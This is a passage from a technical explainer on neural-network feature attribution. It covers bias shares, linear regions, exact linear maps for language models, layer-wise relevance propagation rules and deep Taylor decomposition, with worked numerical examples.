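One could try to spread the constant over the input features instead. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that this has a price. They consider attributions that depend only on the local formula, and so stay the same wherever that formula holds, and ask whether one could recompute the output from the attributions and the input. In general one cannot, because a linear formula in $d$ features has $d$ coefficients and a constant, and $d$ attributions cannot encode $d+1$ numbers. Two different formulas must then share the same attributions, which would make their outputs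 equal throughout the region, and they are not. (The counting step assumes that the attributions vary continuously with the formula. A contrived scheme could otherwise interleave the digits of two numbers in one.)

Because Integrated Gradients is complete, its attributions have to vary even where the network's formula stays the same. At both $(2,1)$ and $(4,1)$ the example network computes $3x_2+1$ and outputs 4, but the share of $x_1$ is $\tfrac43$ at the first input and $\tfrac87$ at the second. Srinivas and Fleuret construct a function for which two features even swap ranks within one region, which they consider counter-intuitive. It is less so if the attributions are meant to explain how the output rose from its baseline value, since each input has its own path from the baseline.

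Assigning the constant to the biases also has a drawback. For the saturated function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x=2$, this method attributes the whole output to the outer bias of 1 and nothing to $x$. That is correct for the local formula, but it doesn't show which features mattered.

The constant also depends on the input, through the on/off pattern. In the example it is 1 wherever $h_2$ is on and 0 elsewhere, and $h_2$ is on at $(2,1)$ only because $x_1$ is large enough. In trained networks the constant can carry a lot of information. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, mentions a model that used the constant alone to correctly classify over 30% of the test images in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

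For image networks, Srinivas and Fleuret's FullGrad method turns the bias shares into a map. A convolutional layer applies the same bias at every position in the image, so the shares of that bias form a picture. FullGrad takes the absolute values of these pictures, rescales them, enlarges them to the size of the image and adds them to a map of gradient times input. The result is no longer complete, and it omits the biases of fully connected layers, which have no position in the image. Keeping the signs instead of taking absolute values worked better for finding the pixels that distinguish a handwritten 8 from a 3, but worse in the main tests on photographs.

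### Networks without biases

If a ReLU network has no biases, the constant is zero and the gradient accounts for the whole output. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number $k$ multiplies every sum by $k$ and switches no unit on or off. Therefore $f(kx)=k\,f(x)$, a property called homogeneity of degree one. Differentiating both sides with respect to $k$ and setting $k=1$ gives Euler's identity,

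$$\nabla f(x)\cdot x=f(x),$$

or $f(x)=J(x)\,x$ for a network with several outputs. Srinivas and Fleuret's formula follows from the same argument, because multiplying the inputs and the biases by $k$ together also multiplies the output by $k$.

Without its bias of $-1$, the example network has $h=(3,3,0)$ at $(2,1)$ and outputs 3. The gradient is still $(0,3)$, so gradient times input gives $(0,3)$, which now sums to the output. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same scores, since the on/off pattern is constant along the line from zero to $(2,1)$. But the leave-one-out scores are $(-2,3)$ and the Shapley values are $(-1,4)$, because both methods use inputs such as $(0,1)$, where the pattern is different. An exact linear formula with no constant term therefore does not determine how to attribute the output.

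The research company Arcadia Science (2025) traces interest in these exact formulas to work on simple ReLU networks without biases. Later work extended the formulas to networks that generate images, and then to language models.

### How far the formula reaches

A linear region is the set of inputs that share one formula. In the example network, the three hidden units correspond to three lines that divide the plane into seven regions, each with a different formula. Stargalla and colleagues found that researchers use six definitions of a linear region, which are not equivalent and can give different counts. Their own small network has seven on/off patterns, but its output has only three linear pieces, because different patterns can produce the same formula.

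*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) gives upper limits on the number of regions. One layer of $n$ units acting on $d$ inputs produces at most $\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom nj$ regions, so three units acting on two inputs produce at most seven. A network with $N$ hidden units in any number of layers has at most $2^N$ regions, the number of possible on/off patterns of those units.

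The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, because the units of each new layer may cut through the regions formed by earlier layers. *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that if every layer cuts every region into at least $C$ parts, $L$ layers produce at least $C^L$ regions.

Montúfar and colleagues compare a layer to a fold in a sheet of paper to explain how so few units can make so many cuts. A layer that computes $(|x_1|,|x_2|)$ lays all four quadrants of the plane on top of one another, so a line that a later layer draws across the folded sheet appears in all four quadrants of the original. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes a network with $n$ units in each of $L$ layers that has $n^L$ regions. Ten applications of the layer $T$, which produced 1,024 pieces, are the case $n=2$, $L=10$.

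Such networks need carefully chosen weights. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added a little random noise to the parameters of a network that computes a sawtooth with exponentially many teeth, and this removed much of the pattern. Montúfar and colleagues had noted that small enough changes to the parameters preserve every region, but for a network like this, the changes may have to be very small.

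Hanin and Rolnick prove that for networks with random initial weights, the average number of regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of hidden units. Their intuition is that a typical unit's sum does not oscillate much along the segment, so it crosses zero only a few times, whatever the unit's layer. When they trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, the number of regions along a line stayed close to the number of units throughout training.

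Even so, the regions are small. Within a region, every unit's sum $s$ is a linear function of the input plus a constant, so the distance to the nearest boundary is the smallest value of $|s|/\lVert\nabla s\rVert$ over all the units. At $(2,1)$ the example network has

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt2}\approx2.12,\qquad \frac{2}{\sqrt5}\approx0.89,\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx0.71 ,$$

so the formula $3x_2+1$ is safe for moves of up to 0.71 in any direction. In the MNIST networks, the average distance stayed between about $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$, where $N$ is the number of hidden units. For a network with 192 hidden units, that is between 0.002 and 0.008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel from black to white moves the image by 1.

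Outside the region, the formula's error has no general limit, because the gradient there may be completely different. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) make this point in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* about root points, the points around which some methods expand the network. In the example, removing the single feature $x_1$ by setting it to 0 is enough to cause an error. The formula $3x_2+1$ still gives 4, but the input $(0,1)$ lies in another region, and the network's output at that input is 5.

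Some boundaries do not matter, because a unit that switches on has no effect on the output if every route from it to the output passes through a unit that is off. The boundaries are also unevenly spread. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (Özkan and Hirsch, 2026) counts how many times units switched along straight lines between cases in a breast cancer dataset. Training reduced the count between cases of the same class and raised it between cases of different classes. If this holds more widely, a local formula is least reliable for comparing a case with one that has the opposite diagnosis, which is a comparison analysts often want to make.

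Explaining one prediction requires only the region that contains the input, and a single forward pass identifies it. Counting all the regions is harder. Stargalla and colleagues prove that even for one hidden layer, no algorithm can count them exactly in polynomial time unless a widely believed conjecture is false.

### Frozen factors in language models

Most current language models do not use ReLU, and their smoother functions have no linear regions to find. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, nevertheless writes a model's output at one input as an exact linear map. The method rewrites each nonlinear step as $A(x)\,x$, a matrix that depends on the input times the input itself. It then holds $A(x)$ at its current value during the backward pass, which makes it a frozen factor. Golden freezes factors in three kinds of step:

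| Step | Formula | Frozen factor | What stays variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | $x/\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x)}$ | the denominator | $x$ in the numerator |
| Gated activation (SwiGLU) | $\mathrm{Swish}(Wx)\otimes Zx$ | $\mathrm{Swish}(Wx)$ | $Zx$ |
| Attention | $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{\mathsf T}/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$ | the softmax weights | the values $V$ |

Normalisation rescales a token's vector to a standard size. A gated activation multiplies one computed quantity by another, entry by entry, so that the first controls how much of the second passes through. The function $\mathrm{Swish}(z)=z\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$ is similar to ReLU but smooth. Attention gives each token a weighted average of value vectors, which are computed from the tokens available to it. The weights are computed from two other sets of vectors, the queries $Q$ and keys $K$.

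Ordinary derivatives would not reconstruct the output, as normalisation shows. Multiplying $x$ by any positive number leaves $x/\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x)}$ unchanged, so the function is homogeneous of degree zero, and by Euler's identity its ordinary Jacobian times $x$ is zero. If the denominator is instead held constant, the Jacobian times $x$ equals the output of the step.

Backpropagation through the altered model gives what Golden calls the detached Jacobian, with one matrix $J_i^+$ for each input token. The model's output embedding, the vector from which it computes the logits of the next token, is then

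$$y=\sum_i J_i^+\,x_i ,$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$. The models must have no biases in their linear layers, which is true of many open-weight models.

Golden tested the method on Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2. The largest model was a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The relative error was about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit arithmetic. The revised paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), reports a relative error below $10^{-13}$ in 64-bit arithmetic for models of up to 14 billion parameters. The error shrinks with more precise arithmetic, as expected if it comes only from rounding.

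The matrices were close to rank one, meaning that each maps mainly one direction in the input embedding to one direction in the output. Golden measured this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values (the strengths of the matrix along its separate directions) divided by the largest of those squares. Over 100 short phrases, the stable rank for the first token averaged 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest output directions corresponded to plausible next words such as "most" and "first", and the strongest input directions corresponded to words in the prompt such as "bridge".

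The map is exact only at the input for which Golden computed it. Freezing a ReLU's on/off state causes no error at nearby inputs, because the state stays constant until the sum crosses zero. In Swish, the frozen part is a sigmoid, which changes continuously with $z$. At $z=1$, the frozen map gives the correct value of $\mathrm{Swish}(z)$, about 0.731, but the wrong slope. Raising $z$ by 0.1 raises the function by 0.094, while the frozen map predicts a rise of only 0.073. Golden therefore calls the map pointwise linear, and argues that the surrounding space matters less in language models because real inputs are always sequences of whole tokens. But replacing one token with another changes the input much more than the small step in this example, and the matrices have to be recomputed afterward.

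### What exact reconstruction proves

An exact reconstruction of the output does not determine which feature was responsible for it. For example, $f=x_1x_2$ has an output of 12 at $(3,4)$. Freezing $x_1$ at 3 gives the linear function $3x_2$, with shares $(0,12)$. Freezing $x_2$ at 4 gives $4x_1$, with shares $(12,0)$. Both reconstruct 12 exactly, but each assigns the whole output to a different feature.

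With nothing frozen, the gradient is $(4,3)$, and gradient times input gives $(12,12)$. These shares add up to 24, twice the output, because the function is homogeneous of degree two, meaning that doubling both features multiplies their product by four. For a function homogeneous of degree $m$, Euler's identity is $\nabla f(x)\cdot x=m\,f(x)$. Halving the shares gives $(6,6)$, which matches Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value with a zero baseline.

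The gated activation in Golden's first paper has the same structure. Suppose $Wx$ picks out $x_1$ and $Zx$ picks out $x_2$, so that the step computes $\mathrm{Swish}(x_1)\,x_2$. Freezing the Swish factor gives all the credit to $x_2$. But $\mathrm{Swish}(x_1)$ equals $x_1\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(x_1)$, so freezing $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x_1)\,x_2$ instead would give all the credit to $x_1$, and the reconstruction would be just as exact. Similarly, freezing the attention weights gives a token credit for the values it supplies but none for directing attention to other tokens. Anyone designing propagation rules for attention also has to choose whether to credit that effect.

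Exact reconstruction does not even require access to the network. For any input $x\neq0$ and any output $y$, the matrix

$$J=\frac{y\,x^{\mathsf T}}{x^{\mathsf T}x}$$

satisfies $Jx=y$. For the example network it is $(1.6,\ 0.8)$, which gives the shares $(3.2,\ 0.8)$. They add up to 4, although they use nothing but the input and the output. The matrix also has rank one, so neither exactness nor low rank shows that a linear map reflects how a model works.

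Golden's matrices come from the model's own weights and activations, and a small error confirms that the calculation has missed no term. Golden also tried using the matrices to steer models. In one pilot example, mixing a matrix computed from the phrase "The Golden Gate" into a middle layer of Qwen 3 8B made the model continue "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. The two other examples, with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, also brought the bridge into unrelated sentences. These results are some evidence that the matrices contain information about the predicted words, but they do not test how the matrices divide credit among the input tokens.

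## Passing the output back through the layers in shares

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the layers, dividing it among the units of each layer until it reaches the input features. A unit's share is called its relevance. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Samek and colleagues compare LRP to an electrical circuit, where all the current that flows into a junction flows out.

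### The algorithm

The computer first runs the forward pass and stores every activation. It then sets the relevance of the chosen output to its score and the relevance of every other output to zero. From there it works backward one layer at a time.

Let $a_j$ be the activation of unit $j$ in the lower layer and $w_{jk}$ the weight from unit $j$ to unit $k$ in the layer above. Unit $k$ computes the sum $z_k=\sum_j a_jw_{jk}+b_k$. The basic propagation rule, LRP-0, is

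$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_jw_{jk}}{z_k}\,R_k .$$

Each lower unit receives a fraction of $R_k$ equal to the fraction of $z_k$ it contributed, and its relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the units above. Relevance passes through the ReLU unchanged, and a unit that outputs zero has no relevance to pass on.

In the example network at $(2,1)$, the output of 4 consists of 6 from $h_1$, $-2$ from $h_2$ and 0 from $h_3$, so the hidden units have relevance $(6,-2,0)$. The sum in $h_1$ is 3, with 2 from $x_1$ and 1 from $x_2$, so they receive 4 and 2 of its relevance of 6. The sum in $h_2$ is 2, with 4 from $x_1$, $-1$ from $x_2$ and $-1$ from the bias. Dividing its relevance of $-2$ in those proportions gives $-4$ to $x_1$, 1 to $x_2$ and 1 to the bias. The attributions to the inputs are therefore $(0,3)$, and the remaining 1 goes to the bias.

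Bach and colleagues define LRP by a constraint called conservation instead of a single formula. Each unit must pass down as much relevance as it received. They point out that poor rules can also satisfy this constraint. For instance, a rule could divide relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The hidden units in the example would then receive $(3,1,0)$, which adds up to 4 but gives $h_2$ a positive share even though it lowers the output.

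### The other rules

LRP-0 can produce shares far larger than the relevance it divides. A unit with contributions of 100 and $-99.9$ has a sum of 0.1, and LRP-0 turns a relevance of 0.1 into shares of 100 and $-99.9$. The epsilon rule moves the denominator away from zero by a constant $\varepsilon$:

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_jw_{jk}}{z_k+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k .$$

With $\varepsilon=1$, the two shares shrink to about 9.1 and $-9.1$. A unit with a sum of 100 would lose only 1% of its relevance, so the rule mainly reduces the relevance passed back through units with small sums.

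The gamma rule favours positive contributions by enlarging the positive weights. Writing $w^+$ for $\max(0,w)$, it is

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_j(w_{jk}+\gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{0,i}a_i(w_{ik}+\gamma w_{ik}^+)}\,R_k .$$

The 0 under the sum means that the sum includes the bias, treated as a weight on a unit that always equals 1. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues recommend the rule for convolutional layers, where it is hard to separate the positive and negative effects of individual pixels.

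The alpha-beta rule divides relevance among the positive and the negative contributions separately:

$$R_j=\sum_k\left(\alpha\,\frac{(a_jw_{jk})^+}{\sum_i(a_iw_{ik})^+}-\beta\,\frac{(a_jw_{jk})^-}{\sum_i(a_iw_{ik})^-}\right)R_k,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1 .$$

Here $(\cdot)^-$ keeps negative numbers and replaces positive ones with zero. (Bach and colleagues put a plus sign before $\beta$ and require $\alpha+\beta=1$, so their $\beta$ has the opposite sign.) In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016), Samek, Montavon and colleagues favour $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, partly because the resulting maps look sharp.

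With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, only positive contributions count. If the activations are not negative, this gives the $z^+$ rule,

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_jw_{jk}^+}{\sum_i a_iw_{ik}^+}\,R_k ,$$

which the gamma rule approaches as $\gamma$ grows. A positive score then produces no negative attributions anywhere.

For the example network, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Relevance of $(h_1,h_2,h_3)$ | Attributions $(x_1,x_2)$ | Left for the bias and $\varepsilon$ |
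|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (6, −2, 0) | (0, 3) | 1 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon=1$ | (4.8, −1.6, 0) | (0.27, 1.73) | 2 |
| Gamma, $\gamma=1$ | (4.8, −0.8, 0) | (2.13, 1.73) | 0.13 |
| $z^+$ | (4, 0, 0) | (8/3, 4/3) | 0 |

The $z^+$ attributions add up to 4, but they rank $x_1$ first, while all four methods that use only the input-output function ranked $x_2$ first. The rankings differ because $h_2$ lowers the output, so the $z^+$ rule gives it no relevance. The attributions therefore don't reflect that $x_1$ also raises $h_2$, which cancels the effect $x_1$ has through $h_1$. The rule credits the features that drove the units in favour of the score and leaves out the evidence against it. Even $\gamma=1$ is enough to reverse the ranking.

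### Where relevance goes missing

Under LRP-0, unit $k$ passes down a total of

$$R_k\left(1-\frac{b_k}{z_k}\right),$$

and the bias takes the rest. Conservation is therefore exact in a network without biases, or if the biases count as inputs. A bias can also add relevance to what the unit passes on. In the example, $h_2$ has relevance $-2$ but passes down $-3$, because its bias receives $+1$. Bach and colleagues allow the analyst to redistribute the bias's share over the units below. An equal split would change the attributions from $(0,3)$ to $(0.5,3.5)$.

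The epsilon rule loses some relevance even without biases. When the sum $z_k$ is positive, the fraction lost is $(b_k+\varepsilon)/(z_k+\varepsilon)$, which approaches 1 as $\varepsilon$ grows. Of the 2 units of relevance missing in the table, the bias accounts for 0.53 and $\varepsilon$ for 1.47.

The $z^+$ and alpha-beta rules can conserve relevance exactly if their denominators leave out the biases and each unit has contributions of the required sign. With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, the unit $h_1$ has relevance 8. The positive part of the rule distributes 16, and the negative part should subtract 8, but $h_1$ has no negative contributions, so the fraction in that part is undefined. If the program treats it as zero, the final total is 12 instead of 4. An implementation needs a special case for such units.

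Even when conservation is exact, the attributions add up to the output itself, as Srinivas and Fleuret's shares do, rather than to the difference between the outputs at the input and at a baseline.

### Why LRP-0 equals gradient times input

The attributions $(0,3)$ are the same as those of gradient times input, and this holds for every ReLU network. To prove it, write the relevance of each unit as its activation times a factor, $R_k=a_kc_k$. At the output, the relevance is $y$ and the activation is $y$, so the factor is 1. Substituting into LRP-0 gives

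$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_jw_{jk}}{z_k}\,a_kc_k=a_j\sum_k w_{jk}\,\frac{a_k}{z_k}\,c_k .$$

The relevance of unit $j$ is thus also its activation times a factor, namely

$$c_j=\sum_k w_{jk}\,\frac{a_k}{z_k}\,c_k .$$

For a ReLU, $a_k=z_k$ when the sum $z_k$ is positive and $a_k=0$ when it is negative, so the ratio $a_k/z_k$ is 1 or 0, the same as the ReLU's derivative. Replacing the ratio with this derivative turns the formula for $c_j$ into the chain rule for $\partial y/\partial a_j$. The factors start at 1, the derivative of $y$ with respect to itself, so $c_j=\partial y/\partial a_j$ in every layer. At the input, this gives $R_i=x_i\,\partial y/\partial x_i$.

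The proof needs the bias in the denominator, since $z_k$ includes it. Leaving it out would change the attributions in the example to $(\tfrac43,\tfrac83)$.

Ancona and colleagues credit two groups with proving the equality in 2016, and extend the argument to other activation functions. For an activation function $f$, the epsilon rule with a negligible $\varepsilon$ is equivalent to backpropagating with $f(z)/z$ in place of the derivative $f'(z)$, then multiplying by the input. This takes only a few lines of code to implement, by overriding the derivative of the activation function. If $f(0)=0$, as with ReLU or the hyperbolic tangent, $f(z)/z$ is the average slope between 0 and $z$. The sigmoid equals 0.5 at zero, so its ratio grows without bound in magnitude as $z$ approaches zero. At $z=0.01$ the ratio is about 50, while the true slope is 0.25. In a sigmoid network that Ancona and colleagues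 trained on handwritten digits, the attributions were concentrated on a few pixels.

For ReLU networks, the equality means that LRP-0 depends only on the input-output function, even though its computation uses every layer. It is therefore still affected by shattered gradients. In the example, as $x_1$ falls towards 1 while $x_2$ stays at 1, the activation of $h_2$ shrinks to zero. Yet just before $h_2$ switches off, LRP-0 still sends about $-2$ through it to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. Both messages then drop abruptly to zero, and a deep network has many such jumps.

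The gamma rule removes this one. Its factors obey a similar recursion,

$$c_j=\sum_k (w_{jk}+\gamma w_{jk}^+)\,\frac{\max(0,z_k)}{\sum_{0,i}a_i(w_{ik}+\gamma w_{ik}^+)}\,c_k ,$$

which Samek and colleagues describe as a smooth variant of the chain rule. For $h_2$ with $\gamma=1$, the fraction is $\tfrac13$ at $(2,1)$ and falls continuously to 0 as the unit switches off, because the denominator stays positive while the numerator shrinks. The smoothing takes one backward pass, where SmoothGrad averages many. The price is that the result no longer follows the gradient of the function, which is how the ranking in the table came to reverse.

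### Different rules at different depths

Early applications of LRP used one rule throughout the network. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) write that LRP-0 and the epsilon rule gave noisy maps in deep networks, while the alpha-beta rule gave clean maps that barely depended on the class. For a photograph containing a cat and a dog, its maps for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" highlighted the same areas.

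A second output for the example network, $y'=2h_1$, shows how this can happen. At $(2,1)$ it equals 6. LRP-0 gives $(4,2)$ for $y'$ and $(0,3)$ for $y$, so it distinguishes the two outputs. The $z^+$ rule gives $(4,2)$ for $y'$ and $(\tfrac83,\tfrac43)$ for $y$. Both are in the ratio two to one, because the outputs differ at this input only in a negative contribution.

Practitioners therefore began to mix rules, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues call a composite strategy. They typically use the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers near the output, where the classes separate, and the alpha-beta or gamma rule in the convolutional layers below, where noise would accumulate. In the example, using LRP-0 for the output layer and $z^+$ for the first layer gives $(2,2)$. LRP-0 preserves the negative relevance of $h_2$, but $z^+$ then passes all of it to $x_1$, the only feature that raises $h_2$.

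The input layer often needs its own rule, because the gamma and alpha-beta rules are designed for non-negative activations, and preprocessed pixel values can be negative. One option uses the permitted range of pixel values. Another, the flat rule, divides each unit's relevance equally among its inputs. Applying the flat rule to more of the lower layers makes the map coarser, until it shows only roughly where the object is.

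*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies the same pattern to tissue images, with $\varepsilon=1$ in the classification layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. Software makes such mixtures easy to build. Zennit, for example, includes the $z^+$, gamma, flat and bounded-input rules as ready-made components, listed in *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*.

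Until 2019 the case for mixing rested mostly on how the maps looked. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested it by measuring how much of the positive relevance fell inside a box drawn around the object. They used VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, and CaffeNet, a shallower classifier, on about 10,000 images from Pascal VOC, which often show several kinds of object. For objects whose boxes covered at most a quarter of the image, the average fractions were:

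| Method | CaffeNet, Pascal VOC | VGG-16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Composite ($\alpha=2$, flat rule at the input) | 0.307 | 0.397 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| Alpha-beta throughout, $\alpha=2$ | 0.205 | 0.332 |
| Alpha-beta throughout, $\alpha=1$ | 0.163 | 0.306 |
| Equal relevance for every pixel | 0.100 | 0.128 |

The advantage depends on small objects. Over all ImageNet images, the best composite scored 0.714 and the uniform alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=2$ scored 0.706, but composites with $\alpha=1$ scored only 0.690.

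The test also assumes that the networks recognise an object from the object itself, not its surroundings. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this and found that blanking out the box lowered the score more than blanking out an equal area around it. That supports the assumption on average, but not for every class. Samek, Montavon and colleagues had used relevance outside the box as evidence that a network relies on context, and found a lot of it for chairs and sofas in Pascal VOC and little for aeroplanes and sheep. If the network uses the rest of the room to recognise a sofa, a map confined to the sofa would score well on the box test but leave out part of what the network used.

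No mixture of rules is best for every task. Samek, Arras and colleagues report that the epsilon rule worked well on a text classifier. For a network that answers questions about pictures of coloured shapes, they used $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ throughout the image-processing part, because it had outperformed a composite in earlier tests. They suggest trying the same setting first on any unfamiliar ReLU network, since it has no constant to tune. If an objective measure of explanation quality is available, they suggest searching for the combination of rules and constants that scores highest on it. The explanation then depends on that measure as well as on the network. Taylor expansions are the usual candidate for a justification that does not depend on trial and error.

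### Cost compared with repeated runs

LRP needs one forward and one backward pass, whatever the number of features. Samek and colleagues measured how many explanations per second three methods produced on the same hardware:

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 204.1 | 188.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| Occlusion | 2.4 | 4.0 |

Occlusion reran the network for each 32-by-32-pixel patch, moving 16 pixels at a time, and finer patches would have made it even slower. Integrated Gradients evaluated the gradient 25 times per image, with five steps from each of five starting points. LRP took only about three times as long as a forward pass, which makes it practical to explain every image in a large dataset.

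Gradient times input needs the same two passes, so LRP saves computation only compared with methods that run the network repeatedly. LRP also takes more work to set up, because the analyst needs access to every layer and a rule for every type of layer. A max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest of several activations, usually passes all its relevance to that activation. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations by constants fixed after training, has no rule of its own, so the analyst first merges it into the neighbouring linear layer, which leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

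### Averaging LRP over many inputs

Analysts sometimes average attributions over altered copies of an input, such as copies with added noise or different colours, to see which parts of an explanation are stable. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, ask how many copies are needed.

They write LRP as a product of matrices, one per layer, just as the chain rule writes the gradient as a product of Jacobians. Each entry is the fraction of an upper unit's relevance that goes to one lower unit, so every column adds up to 1. For the $z^+$ rule in the example,

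$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac23&1&0\\[2pt]\tfrac13&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac23\\[2pt]\tfrac13\end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplying by the output of 4 gives $(\tfrac83,\tfrac43)$. Multiplying all the weights into a unit by 10 would multiply the corresponding entries of the Jacobian by 10, but it would leave these fractions unchanged.

The bounds on alpha-beta attributions therefore do not depend on the size of the weights. If LRP starts from a relevance of 1 instead of the score, and the network has $n$ layers, each feature's attribution lies in a range of width at most

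$$1\ \text{ if }\beta=0,\qquad (1+2\beta)(2+2\beta)^{n-1}\ \text{ if }\beta>0 .$$

The corresponding bound for gradients contains the product of the norms of all the weight matrices, which can be very large.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, turns a range into a number of copies. For a range of width $r$, the average over $m$ copies is within $t$ of its expected value with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

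$$m\ge\frac{r^2}{2t^2}\ln\frac2\delta .$$

With $\beta=0$, 185 copies are enough to bring one feature's average within 0.1 of its expected value with 95% probability. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$ for both LRP and gradients, so LRP's theoretical advantage comes entirely from the constant $r$.

That advantage is smaller in practice than it sounds. When $\beta=0$, the attributions add up to 1, so the average share of a pixel in an image with 50,176 pixels is about 0.00002, and an error of 0.1 is about 5,000 times as large. With $\beta=1$ and ten layers, the bound on the range is 786,432, which is too wide to be useful. The gamma rule has a bound only if $\gamma$ is large enough to limit negative contributions, so the weights still matter indirectly. Even then, the bound more than doubles with each layer, although the rule itself approaches $z^+$, whose range is 1, as $\gamma$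 grows.

Independence from the size of the weights also has a drawback. Binder and colleagues suggest that it explains why, in earlier work, LRP maps changed little when researchers randomised the weights of the upper layers.

Binder and colleagues averaged attributions over 25, 50 or 100 altered copies of each of 1,000 ImageNet images, then measured the distance between two independent averages. With two convolutional networks and a transformer, the distances for squared gradients and gradient times input were roughly 50 to 78,000 times those for the alpha-beta rule. Much of that gap reflects the different scales of the attributions. After they rescaled the averages to equal length, the ratio was between about 2 and 9 for $\beta=0$, and between 0.9 and 3.5 for $\beta=1$. On the transformer, the gradient-based averages were closer together than those for the gamma rule in every setting.

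## Do Taylor expansions justify the propagation rules?

In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) acknowledged that the choice of LRP's rules had been mainly heuristic, and set out to derive the rules from Taylor expansions, one for each unit of the network. Kohlbrenner and colleagues call this method, deep Taylor decomposition, the mathematical foundation of LRP. The derivation works for a single ReLU unit, but extending it to a deep network takes further assumptions that are much harder to defend.

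### The derivation for one unit

A first-order Taylor expansion describes a function $f$ by its value and slope at a chosen point $\tilde x$:

$$f(x)=f(\tilde x)+\nabla f(\tilde x)\cdot(x-\tilde x)+\varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ stands for the higher-order terms. If $\tilde x$ is a root point, so that $f(\tilde x)=0$, the first term vanishes. Each feature's share of the output is then its slope at the root point times its distance from the root point. The root point acts as a baseline. Montavon and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a building, for which a good root point is the same photograph with the building blurred and everything else unchanged.

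Such points are hard to find for a whole network, but easy for one ReLU unit $a=\max(0,\,w\cdot x+b)$. Where the unit is on, it is linear, so $\varepsilon=0$. Its sum reaches zero along a whole line or plane, and every point there is a possible root. To pick one, start at $x$ and move in some search direction $v$ until the sum is zero:

$$\tilde x=x-t\,v,\qquad t=\frac{w\cdot x+b}{w\cdot v}.$$

At that point the slope jumps, and the derivation uses the slope from the side where the unit is on. The share of feature $i$ is then

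$$R_i=w_i\,(x_i-\tilde x_i)=\frac{w_iv_i}{\sum_j w_jv_j}\,a .$$

The shares add up to $a$ whatever the direction, so the direction only decides how they divide it.

The $z^+$ rule comes from moving only the inputs that raise the sum. If $v_i=x_i$ where $w_i$ is positive and $v_i=0$ elsewhere, then $w_iv_i=x_iw_i^+$, and the formula for $R_i$ becomes the $z^+$ rule. For the unit $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2-1)$ of the example network, which equals 2 at $(2,1)$, the direction is $(2,0)$ and $t=\tfrac12$, so the root point is $(1,1)$. The feature $x_1$ moves by 1 with a slope of 2, so it receives all 2 units of relevance, while $x_2$ does not move and receives none.

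Other directions lead to other rules for the same unit:

| Search direction | Root point | Shares of $(x_1,x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $z^+$ rule: $(2,0)$ | $(1,1)$ | $(2,0)$ |
| Gamma rule, $\gamma=1$: $(4,1)$ | $(\tfrac67,\tfrac57)$ | $(\tfrac{16}7,-\tfrac27)$ |
| Towards the origin: $(2,1)$ | $(\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$ | $(\tfrac83,-\tfrac23)$ |
| Shortest route, the $w^2$ rule: $(2,-1)$ | $(1.2,\,1.4)$ | $(1.6,\,0.4)$ |

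All four expansions are exact. The direction towards the origin gives the same shares as Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gave for this unit. The shortest route gives shares in proportion to the squared weights, here 4 to 1.

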